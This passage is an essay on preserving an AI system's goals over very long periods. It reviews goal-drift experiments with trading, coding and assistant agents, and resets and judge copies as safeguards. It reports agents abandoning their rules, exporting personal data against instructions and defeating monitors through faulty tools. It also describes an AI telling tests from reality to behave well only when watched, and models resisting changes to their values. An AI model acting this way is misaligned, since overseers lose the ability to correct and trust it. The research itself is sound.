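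Anthropic also interviews each model when retiring it and keeps the transcript with the weights. The transcript gives later inspectors a second kind of record, though a short one. To inspect an agent, they would also need its standing instructions, its notes from earlier work and the tools it can use, because its behaviour depends on these too.

### Goals that change without an error

Finnveden and colleagues concede that error correction does not protect against unpredictable changes that come from processing data correctly. An AI that acts in the world has to learn facts and adjust its rules of thumb. Whether its goals can stay the same as it does this depends on how it stores them.

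Finnveden thinks preserving an AI's goals would be easy if they were stored in a separate file, such as a formula for scoring outcomes, that learning never changed. An institution could protect that file with copies and codes while the rest of the AI changed. But goals may instead be spread through the whole system, as they seem to be in people, whose values are a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. New experience could then shift them. Finnveden and colleagues wrote mostly with this harder case in mind, and present language models look more like it, since nobody can identify a part of their weights that holds only the goals.

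Even storing a goal in a separate file might not preserve it, because the goal refers to things in the world, and the AI's idea of those things is outside the file. Peter de Blanc described this problem in 2011 and called it an ontological crisis. It arises when an agent learns a better model of the world that doesn't include the objects its goal refers to.

Suppose an AI has the goal of keeping as many trees alive in a valley as possible, and its map lists 400 aspens. It then learns that all 400 are stems growing from the roots of a single plant. If "tree" means the whole plant, loggers can cut down every stem without loss because the roots will grow new ones, but if it means a stem, they would destroy everything the AI was protecting. The founders never had to choose between these meanings. The file still contains the same words, and the AI made no mistake in reaching its new understanding.

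People have the same difficulty with old laws, as the dispute over lending at interest shows. But an AI holding a goal for a million years would have to settle such questions repeatedly, and later answers would build on earlier ones.

### Testing agents with a stock portfolio

Researchers have begun to measure goal drift, in which an agent's behaviour moves away from its original objective. In the experiments that follow, the researchers did not change the weights, so a checksum would not have detected any change.

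Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. The system prompt, standing instructions that come before everything else, gave the agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented three months, in which the agent received news and money and could buy or sell stocks. Some stocks served its goal, while others served the opposing goal of profit.

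The team then pressured the agent with news articles about rival funds doing better and emails from stakeholders complaining about the fund's direction, but nobody told it to change its goal. To measure drift, the team compared the share of available money that the agent put into the right stocks with and without this pressure. A drop from 80% without pressure to 60% with it would give a drift score of 0.2.

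All four models drifted. When the system prompt only stated the goal, drift scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits. Scores fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". Pressure caused the most drift when it appealed to values from the models' training, for example by arguing that a change of course would help pensioners.

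In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, switched back even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). It fell slightly short only in selling old stocks in the most difficult conditions. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, drifted substantially after 16 steps. The models were generally worse at selling the wrong stocks they already held than at buying the right ones.

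Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the difficulty of switching back. The first was that the agent loses its goal because the instructions are far behind it, but a long stretch of meaningless filler had much less effect than real work. The second was that the agent imitates its own past behaviour. A history of nonsense replies disrupted it, as this explanation predicts, though most of the correlations behind the explanation were not statistically significant. The third was that some models stay on course by reminding themselves of the real goal, so a weaker model should do better when it continues a stronger one's record. GPT-4o mini did drift less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the differences were usually not statistically significant, and a large gap between the two models remained.

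### Drift that passes from one agent to another

Newer models did much better on the first test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. None of these is among the strongest models available in late 2026, so the exact results may already be out of date.

They then gave each model the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it continue for ten more steps. Each model's own weights were unchanged, and the original goal still appeared at the start of its input. Even so, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both kept to the goal in their own runs, continued the drift and moved further from the goal. Versions of Claude and Gemini that reason at length before acting usually identified the goal but didn't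 pursue it fully. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

The effect depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered from a predecessor's drift.

Menon and colleagues also changed an agent's goal halfway through by editing its system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, following their own recent behaviour instead of their current instructions. The same tendency caused the failures, though founders might welcome its effect here.

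Traits can also pass from one model to the next when developers train a new model on text that an older one wrote. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training on harmless examples weakened a model's safety, and other work in which training on answers that had passed safety checks still brought out harmful abilities. Developers can't use a checksum to verify that traits were preserved, because the new model's weights are supposed to be different.

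### Drift towards trained values

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents drift more readily toward some values than others. They gave three models a series of 12 programming requests and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. The code contained comments in favour of the opposite value. In one case, the rule was to make a payment service faster by skipping a repeated security check, and the comments were in favour of keeping the check.

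GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly ever broke the rule. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly drifted towards security and privacy, which their developers had presumably trained them to value. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes exported personal data against its rule in response to comments that anonymising the data made it less useful.

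A prompt instruction seems to be a weak way to lock in a goal, since values from training can wear it down within a dozen requests. But the trained values were harder to shift, and founders would try to instill their goal through training. Arike and colleagues tested only goals that came from prompts. They note that models in other experiments have sometimes tried, without instruction, to stop developers from changing their values. An AI that defended its goals this way might keep them longer, but it might also resist an inspector who tried to correct a bad one.

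### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Agents on long tasks produce more text than they can take in at once, so the software around them periodically replaces the older text with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that agents from seven model families never broke a rule before a summary but broke it 30% of the time after a single one. They still obeyed the rule when the summary kept it.

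Some agents also keep notes of past successes and failures and consult them later. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that models which took no unsafe actions without a memory began taking them once they had one. A single incident in an agent's experience could set off the change abruptly.

Das and colleagues let agents edit their own instructions, memory or tools. The agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. Each agent first worked through ordinary tasks, received feedback and updated itself. The team then stopped the updates and tested the agent on new tasks, alongside a copy that had never updated itself.

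The changed agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the unchanged ones failed none. That exaggerates the difference, because the team had searched for tasks that only the changed agent would fail. Across all the tasks tried in the search, changed agents failed 32% of 3,435 attempts and unchanged agents failed 24%. This comparison is fairer, though the search was still aimed at finding failures.

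Most of the failures began with an update that had been useful. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the user asked, though it should have hidden them by default. Another common fault was a rule telling the agent to "always" do something, which made sense for the task at hand but later overrode a safety instruction. The changed agents also completed more of the new tasks, 47% compared with 36%, so a developer who looked only at performance would have approved of the updates.

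### How short the tests are

At 50 tokens a second, a model would get through 100,000 tokens in about 33 minutes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a well-known test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens, or about four and a half days at the same speed. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model goes badly wrong in some runs and rarely recovers. These failures have no clear connection with how full the model's working memory is.

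A million years is about 80 million times as long as four and a half days. There are also too few clean results to learn much about rare failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs of the switching tests, but that is compatible with a true rate of one failure in 80 runs. If each run represented half an hour of work, an agent with that rate would fail about once every 40 hours.

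Founders would not leave a single agent running for a million years, though. Drift within a session does no lasting harm if the next session starts from a clean copy, and the remedies that Finnveden and colleagues propose rely on this.

### Resetting the workers and consulting the original

Their general rule is to give little power to systems that have been running and learning for a long time, and more to those that have hardly changed. For short tasks, the institution would reset each AI to a thoroughly tested state as often as possible. An AI working as an engineer or scientist needs a longer memory, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design or idea. For hard or important questions, the institution would load a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it what it needed to know and ask for a ruling.

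The working AIs would then only need to want to follow the judges' rulings, have a fair idea of what the judges would say, and ask when they were unsure. They would not need to understand every detail of the founders' goal. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier to check than a full set of values, but because it concentrates the risk in the judges, they suggest using several sources of interpretation that settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

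They note that doing this to human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that it might do so for AI systems as well.

The experiments with programming agents show why resets might work better than votes. The ten runs of GPT-5 mini received the requests in different orders, so their backgrounds differed slightly, as those of the AIs in the proposed vote would. By the ninth request all ten were breaking the rule, so a vote would have been unanimous. But a second model that looked only for deliberate violations found none at the first request, so resetting after each request might have prevented most of the drift.

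If a piece of information misled every copy, Finnveden and colleagues would redesign the AI or, failing that, train simple systems to recognise the information and keep it from the other AIs. In the payment service, such a filter would hide comments that warn about security, some of which could be right. An institution that filtered out every argument that changed its AIs' minds would also filter out good arguments.

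### What the judge has to read

A freshly loaded judge has had no chance to drift, but it contains no information about the world since its creation. After ten thousand years it would need a long briefing. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving it only the information the case requires and comparing copies that were given different accounts.

The experiment with inherited drift comes closest to testing this step. Fresh models with intact weights and the original goal received a record that a drifted agent had written, and several adopted the drift. The parallel isn't exact, because the models had to continue the record as if it were their own work, not judge it. GPT-5.1 also recovered, so later models may be able to resist. But if the working AIs write the briefing, the judge's independence depends on them.

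The people or systems that check for drift could also drift, by reading whatever had affected the AI they were examining. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a few unaffected testers would be enough to raise the alarm, and the institution could then reset both the AI and its testers. They also hope for tools that show what is happening inside an AI, so that a supervisor could see that a goal had changed without reading the argument that changed it.

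### What supervisors can miss

According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift is hard to catch while an agent is working because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. A supervisor could approve a long series of designs one at a time without noticing the drift.

Das and colleagues built a monitor that read the agent's written reasoning before the agent could act. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when the agent had written a faulty tool, because the reasoning looked harmless and the fault was in the tool. More monitors of the same kind would not have helped with those cases, since they would have read the same reasoning. The team thinks someone would also have to inspect the outputs.

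Testers can put an AI through simulated crises to see what it does, but a disloyal AI might behave well until it was sure that nobody was testing it. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of an AI that is shown the two prime factors of a famous number its testers couldn't factorise. Multiplying two very large primes is easy, but nobody has a practical way to work out the primes from the product, so the AI could check the factors with one multiplication and know that the situation was real. They suggest supervising the AI closely whenever something so unusual turns up, or examining its goals directly. They think that an institution willing to devote large resources to the problem could probably develop AI that is transparent enough, but they describe this as uncertain.

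### Whether a frozen system could cope

An AI that the institution keeps resetting can't learn much. In the personal-assistant experiment, agents that never changed completed 36% of the tasks and agents that updated themselves completed 47%, which gives a rough idea of how much resetting reduces performance. Over centuries the gap would presumably grow, as the world changed and the original AI's knowledge became more outdated.

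Finnveden and colleagues reply that, for each skill a job requires, researchers could find the smallest change to a trusted AI that would provide it, test the result thoroughly and use that version from then on. They also argue that a dominant institution could tolerate inefficiency. With no rivals, it would need only an AI good enough to keep it in power, and it could forbid anyone else to build a better one. Stopping technological progress would remove most of the need to learn, but it might leave the institution unable to escape when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

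They conclude that an institution could, more likely than not, practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. This is a judgement about what well-funded engineers could eventually do, and no experiment has yet tested the whole scheme.

### Hanson's doubts

Robin Hanson thinks modern societies don't want to be held to explicit rules, and he also doubts that one set of values would spread through space unchanged. In a 1998 essay, which Finnveden and colleagues cite as an alternative to their own view, he pictured space colonists who varied widely, with selection determining which kinds spread.

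Finnveden and colleagues reply to Hanson that distance alone would not make space colonies diverge if every expedition left with the same stable values. Two branches that met again after a million years might have developed different methods, but both would still have a perfectly preserved procedure for settling their differences. Selection needs variation, and error correction would remove the variation caused by copying mistakes. Different experiences would still cause some variation, and Finnveden and colleagues would rely on resets and supervision to keep it small. Their reply therefore depends on the same untested scheme.

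He doubts rules partly because people can grow tired of them or find them inconvenient. AIs that wanted to enforce the founders' rules would not have that weakness. But rules can also stop working when everyone means to follow them. The personal assistants that Das and colleagues tested kept their original safety instructions on file and added new rules of their own, each of which had helped with some task, and the new rules began to override the original instructions.
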